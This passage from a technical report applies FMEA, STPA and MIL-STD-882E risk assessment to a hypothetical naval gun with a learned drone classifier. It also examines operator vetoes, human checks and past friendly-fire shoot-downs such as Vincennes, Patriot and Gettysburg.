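| Wrong class | Labels a friendly aircraft "hostile drone" | The gun shoots the aircraft down |
| Unstable label | Switches between "hostile drone" and "friendly aircraft" | The gun acts on whichever label it has at the time |
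| Late output | Labels a drone correctly, but too late | The gun has no time to stop the drone |
| Unjustified confidence | Gives 92% to a contact unlike anything in its training | The contact passes a rule that should have stopped the gun |

Four labels allow 12 mistakes, three for each kind of contact. In three of the 12, a craft is labelled as clutter. In another three, clutter is labelled as a craft, and in the remaining six, one kind of craft is mistaken for another. Each mistake needs its own row because the consequences differ widely. For example, mistaking a friendly aircraft for a civil one doesn't change what the gun does, since it holds its fire for both.

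Engineers can easily miss an unstable label if they test the classifier on single pictures. On the gun, its effect depends on whether a change of label restarts the eight-second veto count. If the count restarts, a drone may reach the ship before the count ends. If the count continues, the gun may fire on a contact that the classifier labelled friendly a second earlier. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) addresses this kind of problem in automated driving by defining sequences of errors over time and sorting them into patterns.

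The closest published version of an output analysis comes from car engineering. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, start from the seven failure types in the car industry's FMEA handbook: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. They drop "degraded" and "exceeding" for functions that output a category, because a degraded label is just a wrong label and a label can't be slightly too large. They add "early" so that engineers remember to consider it. They apply the list to a cruise control that reads traffic signs.

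Both of the failure types they drop are still useful for analyzing the gun. The classifier outputs a percentage, which can be higher than the evidence justifies. Although a single label can't degrade, the share of wrong labels can rise over months as the enemy changes its drones.

Other lists have gaps too. The naval students Cruz and colleagues named nine safety concerns for sensing in air and missile defence, including losing track of a threat and mistaking a friendly aircraft for one, but did not include unjustified confidence. Miller and Nagy, in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, list biased, skewed and uncertain outputs, borrowing from an earlier survey. Unlike an uncertain output, a confident mistake gives the operator no reason to look again.

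All these lists are short because they leave out the circumstances in which each failure occurs. Every classifier can output the wrong class, so a designer learns nothing from a row that contains only the words "wrong class." Each row also needs a condition from the earlier search for hazards, such as a hovering helicopter or a damaged aircraft returning off its usual path.

### Examining how people made the model

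Factories use a process FMEA to examine each step of production, such as drilling a hole, and ask how it could produce a bad part. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, applies this method to machine learning. It divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying the model's performance in service, and lists 37 potential failures with possible remedies. Its template adds the usual three scores and guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little".

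Schmitt and colleagues' list of data collection failures includes missing data and data that arrive so late that the season has changed. The gun's developers might have recorded data only in summer, when the sun is high. The list also includes the unsynchronised sensors and lost messages that came up in the search for hazards.

The 2025 version had no separate step for labelling. It mentions cleaning up bad labels under preprocessing, but an analyst working through the eleven steps could easily miss the allied helicopter mislabelled in the gun's data. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for constructing the correct answers or rewards used in training, and a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing the hazards of the whole system.

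One training failure is overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its examples and does worse on new ones. The remedy in the 2025 paper is to train several times, each time holding back a different part of the data to test the model.

Testing can hide that problem if the test data are too similar to the training data. Suppose the gun's developers cut one flight into hundreds of pictures and divide them at random between training and testing. The classifier will then be tested on pictures almost identical to those it was trained on, and its score will be too high. The developers should hold back whole flights for testing instead. Schmitt and colleagues recommend an independent data set for this reason. They also recommend using several measures of performance rather than one.

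Installation has six failure modes, more than any other step. They include having no way to return to an earlier version, surrounding software that masks the model's mistakes, and a model that keeps learning in service and learns something wrong. The recommended remedy for the last is to switch off learning in service, as is done on the gun.

Some of the other remedies don't fit their failures. The 2025 paper proposes automatic tuning of the algorithm's settings as a remedy for choosing the wrong algorithm, but tuning could leave the wrong algorithm in place. It proposes recording every change to the data as a remedy for poorly chosen input features. Records help people find the mistake later but don't improve the features. A programme should treat the template as a set of prompts and write its own remedies.

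### What the published trials show

The 2025 paper left a proof of concept to future work. In the 2026 paper, Schmitt and colleagues apply the method to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots and describe it as proven. These applications are good evidence that engineers can carry out the analysis, but only a comparison with another method on the same system could show that it finds faults they would otherwise miss.

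*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) made such a comparison with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for a system that generates pictures from written descriptions. One part of the study examined six steps for filtering the training data, which amounts to a process analysis. Another part treated each of three models in the product as a single item, much as in an output analysis.

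| What they analysed | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Three models working together | 14 | 16 |

A filter could fail by removing too little, removing too much, not working at all, or doing something unintended. As an example of the last type, a filter for non-English text might remove new English words that particular social groups use. Rismani and colleagues had not found this problem widely discussed before.

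The similar totals don't show that the methods are equally thorough. The same person led all the analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The lists were also illustrative. The difference in content is more informative, since only STPA revealed that one team might give another its filtering requirements too late. FMEA can find this failure only if somebody lists the handover as a step. Schmitt and colleagues do something similar by making data requests the first step in their process and listing late requests as a failure of that step.

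### Four rows for the example gun

The table below lists two failure modes from an output analysis and two from a process analysis. All four are catastrophic because each can lead to the gun firing on a friendly aircraft.

| Item | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How people could detect it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Wrong class: labels a damaged friendly aircraft "hostile drone" | Few recordings show damaged aircraft | The gun fires unless a valid reply or a veto stops it | The operator recognises the aircraft | Record more such approaches; require the operator's approval to fire |
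| Classifier | Unstable label on a friendly aircraft | The aircraft turns and its outline changes | The gun fires during a spell of "hostile drone" labels | Ordinary code counts the changes | After two changes, fire only if the operator approves |
| Labelling | Marks an allied helicopter "hostile drone" | Developers sorted recordings by transponder reply | The classifier learns the mistake | A second person labels a sample without seeing the replies | Correct the labels and retrain |
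| Installation | The ship's software shrinks pictures differently from the training software | Two teams wrote the two programs | The classifier makes more mistakes, with no error message | Engineers replay stored recordings on the ship and compare the labels with the laboratory's | Do not accept the gun until the labels match |

A failure in the process analysis can be the cause of a failure in the output analysis. For example, the wrong labels on the helicopter recordings are a process failure, and they become the cause in a "wrong class" row of the output analysis. Writing both rows lets engineers trace errors on the ship back to the developers' labelling. With only the output row, they might attribute the errors to a difficult picture and collect more recordings, which the developers would then mislabel in the same way.

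### Whether the scores mean anything

The occurrence score for the first row depends heavily on the circumstances. In the fault tree's invented figures, the classifier mislabels 0.01% of friendly aircraft in ordinary encounters and 1.81% in the bad condition, when an attack is under way and a damaged aircraft is returning. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives an occurrence scale that runs from below 0.01% to above 5%. The classifier would be near the bottom of that scale in ordinary encounters and much higher in the bad condition.

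The detection score changes with the operating condition. If detection means that either the transponder check or the operator stops the shot, it fails for about one wrong label in 3,000 in ordinary encounters and about one in 12 in the bad condition. A single row of average scores describes neither situation. Engineers can give each condition its own row, but then they need the rates for each.

It is hard to say what an occurrence score would measure in the labelling row. A factory that drills thousands of holes can count the bad ones, but a weapon programme may label its recordings only once, and its developers either used the transponder shortcut or didn't. A score of 3 would express how unsure the analysts are about whether the developers used the shortcut, which they could find out by asking them.

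Ordinary testing is also a poor way to detect that mistake. In the earlier example, this helicopter accounts for one friendly encounter in 2,000, so a random test of 1,000 friendly encounters has about a 61% chance of including none. Even if one appears, its recording probably has the same wrong label as the training recordings, so the test would count the classifier's mistake as a success. The detection score should therefore be 10 until somebody checks the labels independently. The installation row is much easier to score, because engineers can replay the recordings and see whether the labels match.

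Multiplying the scores causes further problems, even when the component is just a switch. A failure that kills someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and gets attention first. The scores are ranks, so an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. The thousand possible combinations also produce only 120 different numbers.

Some researchers have tried to make the scores less subjective by training models to produce them. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews several attempts, including one that predicts risk priority numbers in food supply chains. Such a model learns from past cases, and a new naval classifier has few. Schmitt and colleagues found the usual criteria ambiguous for machine learning, and their 2026 version includes criteria written for it. Clearer definitions should help two teams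 give the same row the same score, but the teams will still lack an error rate if nobody has measured it.

Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, suggest a more useful breakdown of what they call foreseeable misbehaviour. Besides severity, they ask how often people use the system, how often the conditions that trigger the misbehaviour occur, how often it then causes a hazard, and whether anyone can detect and limit it. For the gun, this would separate the share of encounters that occur in the bad condition (5%) from the error rate in that condition (1.81%). If the Navy sent the ship somewhere more dangerous, engineers could update the first figure without changing the second.

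FMEA arguably has uses that matter more than its scores. In a talk that Torc describes on its website, Schmitt said the best thing about the method was that it gives machine learning engineers and safety experts "a shared language". Schmitt and colleagues also recommend the template as a checklist during development and as a place to look for causes after something goes wrong in service, though not as a stand-alone tool.

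Khlaaf's objection is strongest against using FMEA to measure a model's safety or to discover hazards that arise from a whole system. Khlaaf says that engineers are meant to use FMEA within a broader framework, and recommends building on one such as MIL-STD-882E. Navy programmes already work under that standard, so they can keep the FMEA tables without relying on the numbers in them.

For the gun, engineers could rank the four rows by whether an independent check would catch each mistake before the ship sails. The labelling row would come first, because neither ordinary tests nor the transponder check is likely to catch a labelling mistake. Checking a sample of the labels also takes less work than the other repairs.

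## Analysing control actions and the human operator

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not any part of the system has failed. They can apply it to the example gun without first deciding what counts as a "broken" classifier, which was a difficulty with both the fault tree and the failure modes table. They can also apply it to the operator, who gives commands too and may veto a shot.

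Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes its premise that accidents result from inadequate control of a whole system, not just from chains of failed components.

### The four steps on the example gun

Engineers begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss is much the same as a mishap in MIL-STD-882E, though analysts often count a failed mission as a loss too. A hazard has to be a state of the whole system, such as "the gun treats a friendly aircraft as a target". "The classifier is inaccurate" is not a hazard because it describes a cause inside one component.

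They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The gun has three levels of controller. A watch officer at the top switches the gun's automatic mode on and off. The operator, one level down, can veto a shot. A fire control program at the bottom, written in ordinary code, starts the eight-second count and gives the command to fire. Information flows upward. The radar and camera feed the classifier, which sends its label to the program and to the operator's display. The program also receives the result of the transponder check, which shows whether a valid reply has arrived.

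Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. The program's process model is a few stored values, such as "contact 14, hostile drone, no reply". The operator's is a mental picture built mostly from the display. The classifier gives no commands in this diagram, but it supplies part of both models, so one wrong label can make both models wrong at the same time.

In the third step, engineers use four types of unsafe control action to look for situations in which each command would be unsafe. The table applies these types to the program's command to fire and to the operator's veto.

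| Type | Command to fire | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The program does not fire while a hostile drone closes on the ship | The operator does not veto while the program counts down on a friendly aircraft |
| Given | The program fires while the contact is a friendly aircraft | The operator vetoes a shot at a drone that is about to hit the ship |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The program fires two seconds late, when the drone has moved in front of an allied ship | The operator vetoes nine seconds after the count began |
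| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The program keeps firing after the drone has broken up, and a helicopter crosses the line of fire | The veto lapses when the radar loses a friendly aircraft and picks it up again as a new contact |

In every entry, the situation matters as much as the command. Firing is the gun's purpose, and it becomes unsafe only because of what the contact is or what lies behind it.

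The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, such as firing on a friendly contact. A safe decision to fire depends on what the contact is, whose it is, what lies behind it and whether it is still flying, so engineers trace where the program gets each of these facts. The classifier identifies what the contact is, but if the enemy uses the same type of object, only a transponder reply can show that the contact is friendly, and a small drone may carry no transponder.

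Analysing the control actions leads to the case of an allied drone of the same model as the enemy's, which the functional hazard analysis gave little help in finding. The gun shoots the drone down even though every part works, because the control structure has no way to transmit the information that it belongs to an ally. A better classifier wouldn't help if the allied and enemy drones look identical. Allied ships could announce their launches, and the program could then hold fire in that direction until the operator approves.

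The same tracing shows that the program receives no sensor data about what lies behind a target. Many practitioners add a fifth step to turn such findings into safety requirements.

### What the basic method leaves out

Engineers can write "the classifier labels a friendly aircraft 'hostile drone'" as a causal scenario without examining the network's internals. This helps early in a programme, when there may be no trained network to examine. But the scenario does not identify which aircraft the network will mislabel or why, so engineers still need to search through the data, labels and surroundings.

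*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components and found the same gap in published practice. Self-driving cars were the most common subject, five papers dealt with autonomous ships, and the survey lists no weapons. Only two papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. All 31 treated a learned component as a single block.

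Qi and colleagues' version of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds the developers to the control structure as controllers, whose commands include choosing a reward function or a network's settings. It also divides the network into its layers and treats each layer's output as a control action. Qi and colleagues tried it on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error. The unsafe control actions included a developer providing an incomplete reward function and, inside the network, a filter too coarse to extract enough information from the input.

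Adding the developers to the analysis clearly improves it. For the gun, "provide labels for the recordings" becomes a control action, and it is unsafe when the labels depend on transponder replies. This leads analysts to the mislabelled allied helicopter. Extending the analysis to the network's layers is less convincing. No requirement sets the right size for a filter, so analysts face the same difficulty as when they tried to list a network's weights as parts. Another published entry is a gap between the network's estimate of future reward and the true value. Trained networks normally have such gaps, so the entry does not help an engineer tell a dangerous network from an acceptable one.

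Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at finding hazards and causes and ordinary STPA "partial", but they also rated DeepSTPA high in cost and difficulty and STPA low. They were rating their own method and did not count how many real faults each version found, so the comparison is safer to read as a description of what each version covers. More practically, four of the 31 studies in the survey produced test cases as well as requirements. A naval programme could derive test cases from the table above, for example to check whether a veto still applies after the radar loses a contact and finds it again.

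### A trained agent as the controller

The gun's classifier only informs a controller, but a learned function can also be the controller. An agent, the function that reinforcement learning trains to choose actions, may fly a drone by turning sensor readings directly into motor commands, with no separate command such as "avoid the tree". Engineers then have no list of control actions to check against the four types.

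Senczyszyn and colleagues designed RL-STPA for this case, with funding from a US Army contract on machine learning in armaments. They train the agent on the whole mission but analyse the mission in phases. In their example, a simulated drone delivers a package in a forest, and the phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They treat each phase as a control action, so "the agent does not avoid an obstacle" becomes an entry of the first type. They then disturb the simulation with wind, sensor noise or delays and look for the conditions in which the unsafe actions appear.

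*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), reports that the agent's success at avoiding obstacles fell from 100% to 55% in heavy wind, then rose to 95% after the team added wind to the training. The 2026 paper gives a fuller and slightly different account of the drop, with 20 runs at each wind speed.

| Wind | Successful runs out of 20 |
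|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 |
| 9 m/s ("medium") | 11 |
| 18 m/s ("heavy") | 8 |

The 55% is therefore the paper's success rate for medium wind, and its rate for heavy wind is 40%. The paper describes the extra training but leaves its results to future work, so the 95% comes only from the slides. Eleven successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about a third to three quarters. The fall is too large to be chance, but the percentages are only rough estimates.

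Wind is an obvious thing to test on a small drone, and an ordinary robustness test would have exposed the same weakness. STPA contributed more to a less prominent result. In the first step, the team set a constraint that the drone stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. According to the paper, the drone broke this constraint even in calm air, but a team that recorded only successes would have missed this, because every run in which the drone reached the other side counted as a success, and all of them did. The slides, however, describe the same condition as "minimum separation maintained".

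The four types also fit continuous control imperfectly. The team attributed most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, which it classified as "stopped too soon, applied too long". But a turn that is too gentle is a different fault from one that ends early, and it needs a different remedy. Analysts of a learned controller should give "too much or too little" its own row.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, including wind up to 4.5 m/s. One run in 20 failed at that speed. That failure rate might be tolerable for a package but not for a weapon. The researchers acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases and that the simulation may differ from reality.

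### STPA beside the older methods

The best direct comparison of STPA with FMEA for a learned system is by Rismani and colleagues. Only STPA revealed that requirements were handed over late between two teams. In both this case and that of the ally's drone, each part worked, but there was a problem between them. Neither case shows that STPA finds more hazards in general. The published adaptations don't show this either, because their creators chose the systems and did the analyses.

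Each method can miss some of the gun's hazards. The fault tree clearly shows the shared power supply, but an STPA analyst could miss it, because a control diagram shows commands and information and may leave out electrical power. STPA is better at finding the veto that lapses when the radar renumbers a contact. FMEA would find this failure only if someone had already listed "remember the veto" as a function.

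STPA also takes a lot of work. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports on two analyses of reinforcement learning systems, one of them an artificial pancreas that sets insulin doses. Three analysts met about every two weeks from February to August 2023. One had developed such algorithms and worked closely with physicians, but the team still did not consider how a clinic would operate the device. Rismani and colleagues needed only 10 to 12 hours per analysis, though the difference partly reflects how far a team chooses to take the analysis.

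The number of cases grows quickly. If the gun has six control actions and each can be unsafe in four ways, analysts have 24 questions to answer. If the answers depend on five yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the receiver works and whether an ally is nearby, there are 24 × 2⁵ = 768 cases. Analysts have to group most of them, and a poor grouping can hide a hazardous case.

The result depends on the diagram, which people draw from their own understanding. If nobody draws the technician who updates the radar software as a controller, no one will ask when an update would be unsafe. A second team can draw the diagram independently, and comparing the two will reveal some omissions.

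STPA also gives no probabilities. It counts a control action as unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a worst-case environment, so it lists cases that arise every week alongside cases that may never arise. Engineers can add the scenarios it finds to the fault tree, but they have to get the rates from another source.

### When the operator has the wrong picture

A person can give a dangerous command that makes sense given the information in front of them. Kroll and Berzins describe how this happened aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The bridge crew meant to slow down, but they did not realise that the ship's two propellers were no longer locked to the same throttle setting, and their command put the ship into a turn. The crew then lost track of which console had control.

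This is mode confusion, in which a person misunderstands what state a machine is in and what it will do next. In STPA terms, the control action "reduce throttle" was safe when the propellers were linked and unsafe when they were not, and the crew's process model was wrong about whether they were linked.

Feedback can make an operator's correct action look like a mistake. In the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, a failed speed sensor caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer limited the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The pilot held the nose too high. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles, and lowering the nose, which was the correct action, could set it off again.

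The gun's designers could create a similar trap with the veto count. The display might restart at eight seconds whenever the classifier changes its label, while the program's own count continues. An operator who sees the display jump from two seconds back to eight will expect more time, but the gun will fire when the display shows six seconds left.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a way to search for such traps. The analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine side by side, marks every point where information passes between them, and lists how each exchange could go wrong. In the paper's invented example, an AI aid recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The recommendation might change too often or take too long to understand.

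They say a controller who repeatedly gets recommendations that make no sense may start to ignore them all, which they call disuse, or accept them without understanding, which they call misuse. On the gun, a label that flickers between "hostile drone" and "friendly aircraft" could lead one operator to veto everything and another to let every count run out. Both would have stopped checking the label, although only the second would look calm to a supervisor.

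### Can a human check lower the rating?

In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) address a problem with highly critical learned functions, which need a code review that nobody can usefully perform. To lower a function's criticality rating and so avoid the review, they propose that designers build in human checks and that NOSSA examine these checks with interdependence analysis, a method for studying how people and machines support each other.

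The method uses a table with a row for each capacity that a task needs. In each row, analysts record who or what performs it and who can support the performer. They colour-code how capable each is, with green for fully capable, yellow for less than perfectly reliable, orange for some capacity but not enough, and red for none. Analysts then consider whether the performer and supporter can each observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it.

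Nagy and Miller apply the table to the robot-delivery scenario. The user's screen has seven functions that reduce the software's autonomy: taking over manually, following the robot's actions and changing who receives a package, cancelling a delivery, checking the recipient by eye, aborting the operation, changing the required chance of success, and replacing a learned method with a traditional one. They conclude that an evaluator could rate the software's criticality as relatively low for the function that selects inputs to the mission plan, because the user can inspect and correct the statistics. A person can also check the choice made by the network that recognises the recipient, but Nagy and Miller warn that other systems may not allow this and that the programme "may have to assume risk".

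The table would be useful for the gun. An operator who has to identify an aircraft on the camera might be rated yellow on a clear afternoon and orange at night or in haze. An orange rating would mean that the person at the console does not provide an adequate check, which a design drawing would not show. The colours are subjective, though, and people who want a lower rating for their programme have a reason to choose yellow.

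Kroll and Berzins dispute the general assumption behind such proposals, that a human supervisor will correct an automated system's mistakes. They give three main reasons.

People come to over-rely on automation that usually works, and their attention drifts, as a security guard's does after hours of watching uneventful camera feeds. Interfaces can cause mode confusion. Skills decay without practice, as the 2021 project also noted, yet automation leaves people responsible for the hardest moments. Kroll and Berzins call this combination the paradox of automation, because fewer people are responsible for more of the system's behaviour while knowing less about its current state.

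False alarms can also lead operators to dismiss real ones. Before a 2009 train crash in Washington killed nine people, an alarm had reported the faulty track circuit that failed to detect a stopped train. Dispatchers were getting about 8,000 such alarms a week and did not treat this one as unusual.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Nagy and Miller list over-trust and misunderstanding among the ways a system can fail, and they concede that final approval means nothing if the user does not know enough to judge the algorithm's output. Kroll and Berzins accept that a careful division of work and a good interface can support safe operation, but they object to treating oversight as sufficient.

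Researchers still disagree about how much credit an operator's check deserves before anyone has measured its effectiveness. Nagy and Miller rely on training to deal with errors that users introduce. Kroll and Berzins say that training and experience can reduce mode confusion but not complacency. If they are right, a well-trained operator can still be a poor safeguard against a classifier that is nearly always correct. The control category does not reflect this weakness, because engineers assign it according to whether someone has time to intervene, not how often that person succeeds.

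### Three shoot-downs

In each of three accidents with official findings, a missile was fired at a civil or friendly aircraft although people had some opportunity to stop it.

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was a descending F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civil transponder code. It attributed the crew's errors to stress, fixation on the task and unconsciously distorting the data to fit an attack they expected.

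The crew would have done better to rely on the recorded data, so over-reliance on automation does not explain this case. The case still counts against the assumption that a person improves the decision, because the people in the loop introduced a mistake that the machine had not made and did not correct it even though the display was right.

The Patriot air defence system is the clearest example of over-reliance. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. In April another battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The British board of inquiry found that the way the Tornado was flying had led the system to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew got no identification reply from the aircraft. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought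 that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar diagnosis in 2005, finding that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control. The diagnosis agrees with Kroll and Berzins, and the recommendation agrees with Nagy and Miller. The two are consistent if the added involvement gives operators a judgment to make and time to make it, rather than just adding a button to press.

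The most recent case is the closest to the example gun. On 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit its target after the two crew had ejected, and the second passed about one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

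The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. So had Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and fighters, and it was down for about three hours that evening. The Gettysburg's watch team nevertheless believed that both were working and that all the friendly aircraft had landed. They had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the strike group had misidentified one of them as an anti-ship missile.

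The investigators found that the captain had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing factors: too few opportunities for the cruiser and the strike group to train together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough.

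Mistaken trust in equipment played a part here, as Kroll and Berzins would expect, but the mistake was to assume that a silent system was working. With the gun, the same mistake would be to treat "no valid reply" as evidence about the aircraft when the ship's own receiver was at fault. Poor joint training also mattered, which gives some support to Nagy and Miller's reliance on training. It equally shows what happens when a design depends on training that the fleet does not have time to provide.

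All three accidents involved explicitly programmed systems, but they are still relevant to how an operator would respond to a learned function's output. An operator sees a label on a screen and usually cannot tell whether a programmer's rule or a trained network produced it. Stress, missing replies and a strong expectation of attack would affect the operator in much the same way in either case. The accidents are not evidence of how often a learned function would be wrong.

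A learned classifier could make the operator's task harder because it may confuse contacts that no person would think alike, leaving the operator less chance of knowing when to doubt it. If a written rule confuses fast, diving aircraft with missiles, people can learn that it does so and engineers can narrow the rule, but no one can fix a trained network by editing a line of code.

The three cases also cannot be used to estimate how often human checks fail. They are known because the checks failed, and there is no matching list of occasions when somebody stopped a wrong shot. They do show that trained crews can fail in all these ways, which is enough to reject a claim that a veto works simply because someone is at the console.

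### What the eight-second veto would need

The operator needs evidence that does not come from the classifier. Besides the label and the time left, the display should show the camera image, the contact's height and path, and any friendly flights expected in the area. It could show this evidence before the label so that the operator forms a view first, although this would use some of the eight seconds.

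The gun must also distinguish an aircraft's failure to reply from a failure of the receiver. The ship could regularly query a transponder of its own and display the result. If the last test failed, the program should stop treating the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility and require the operator's approval to fire. A note in a maintenance log is not enough, judging by the Gettysburg case, because the watch team may still believe that the equipment works.

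The eight-second veto countdown limits how many contacts one operator can judge. If an operator needs five seconds to find a contact on the screen, look at the picture and decide, two contacts that appear together need ten seconds, so the gun may fire on the second contact before the operator has finished judging it. The program could start the second countdown five seconds later, but a drone flying at 50 metres a second would come 250 metres closer in that time. Designers can add an operator, accept the delay or stop claiming the veto as a safeguard when contacts appear together.

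The controls should make the gun's state unambiguous. The display and the program should share one count. A veto should stay in force when the classifier changes its label, and carry over when the radar loses a contact and finds one nearby. If the program cannot determine whether the new contact is the same aircraft, it should prompt the operator again before firing.

Operators have to practise with wrong labels because, at the gun's hypothetical error rate of one friendly encounter in a thousand, they might serve for years without seeing the mistake the veto exists to stop. Instructors can insert recordings of friendly aircraft labelled hostile into drills, mixed with drones and enough other work to make the drills realistic. The drills also measure how often operators catch the error. If operators miss 80% of the wrong shots under heavy load, as in the fault tree's bad condition, the veto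 stops one in five.

The captain and the instructors also influence whether operators use the veto. Patriot crews had learned to trust the system and act fast. Operators will learn to do the same if they expect a reprimand for letting a drone through but none for failing to question a label. The ship's orders should state that a veto made in reasonable doubt is correct even if the contact turns out to be hostile, and the captain has to accept that some drones will get closer as a result. Until drills have shown that the veto works, the programme should plan for the full index 1 analysis of the classifier.

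## Estimating how likely a mishap is

Before the example gun goes to sea, an official must accept the risk that it will fire on a friendly aircraft. Engineers rated the severity as catastrophic in the functional hazard analysis (FHA). They now must estimate the probability, which determines the level of risk and therefore how senior the official needs to be.

### Probability levels and the risk matrix

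The Department of Defense sorts probabilities into six levels. MIL-STD-882E describes each one in words, and an optional appendix adds example figures.

| Level | In the life of one item, the mishap | Example figure |
|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | is likely to occur often | 0.1 or more |
| B, Probable | will occur several times | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
| C, Occasional | is likely to occur sometime | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
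| D, Remote | is unlikely, but possible | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
| E, Improbable | is so unlikely that it may never happen | under 0.000001 |
| F, Eliminated | cannot occur | none |

Engineers can use level F only if the hazard has been eliminated, which training and warnings cannot do. They combine the other levels with severity to determine the risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
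|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The Remote level is very wide, so a programme could make a gun mishap a hundred times less likely and still have a Serious risk. A representative of the weapon's users must agree before an official accepts a Serious or High risk. Local rules can be stricter. The Air Force test complex AEDC (2026), for example, treats Serious software risks as High.

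The Department of Defense prefers figures to words when representative data exist, but even with good data the probability level can depend on what analysts count. Robert Smith of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, used mine-resistant vehicles as an example in a briefing on the standard. About 20,000 were in use overseas in September 2012. They had rolled over 751 times in almost five years, and 21 of those rollovers had killed 32 Americans. The hazard's rating was "Occasional", which Smith called a professional but subjective judgement, open to dispute. The 751 rollovers among 20,000 vehicles are a rate of 3.8%, which is Probable on the appendix's figures. Counting only the 21 fatal rollovers gives 0.105%, just inside Occasional.

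### Why software gets a criticality index instead

For software, the Department of Defense uses the criticality index from the FHA instead of these levels, because engineers lack the records of failures in earlier copies that they would have for a pump. A low index number means that the function needs more work, not that its design is unacceptable.

Engineers then have to judge how much the software adds to the risk. They can follow an optional appendix and count the safeguards that would remain after a software defect. For a catastrophic or critical mishap, the software's contribution is rated High if no independent interlock remains, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

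If the gun's classifier mislabels an aircraft, the transponder check and the operator can still prevent a wrong shot, so the error's contribution is Medium. If battle damage has disabled the aircraft's transponder, only the operator can prevent it and the contribution is Serious. Engineers can assign these ratings without estimating any failure rates, but an operator who fails to stop 80% of wrong shots then counts the same as one who fails to stop 1%.

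The objections to using failure rates are weaker for a learned function than for explicitly programmed software. A classifier makes errors often enough for engineers to measure the rate by running it on labelled recordings. Measurement also matters more because reading the code, the usual alternative, reveals so little about a network. But the measured rate depends on the conditions in the recordings as well as on the network, and a new classifier has no service history to show whether those conditions match the ones at sea.

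Other organisations have been more willing to use software failure probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, on quantifying the probability that a protection system's software will fail. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at its highest safety level. It also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

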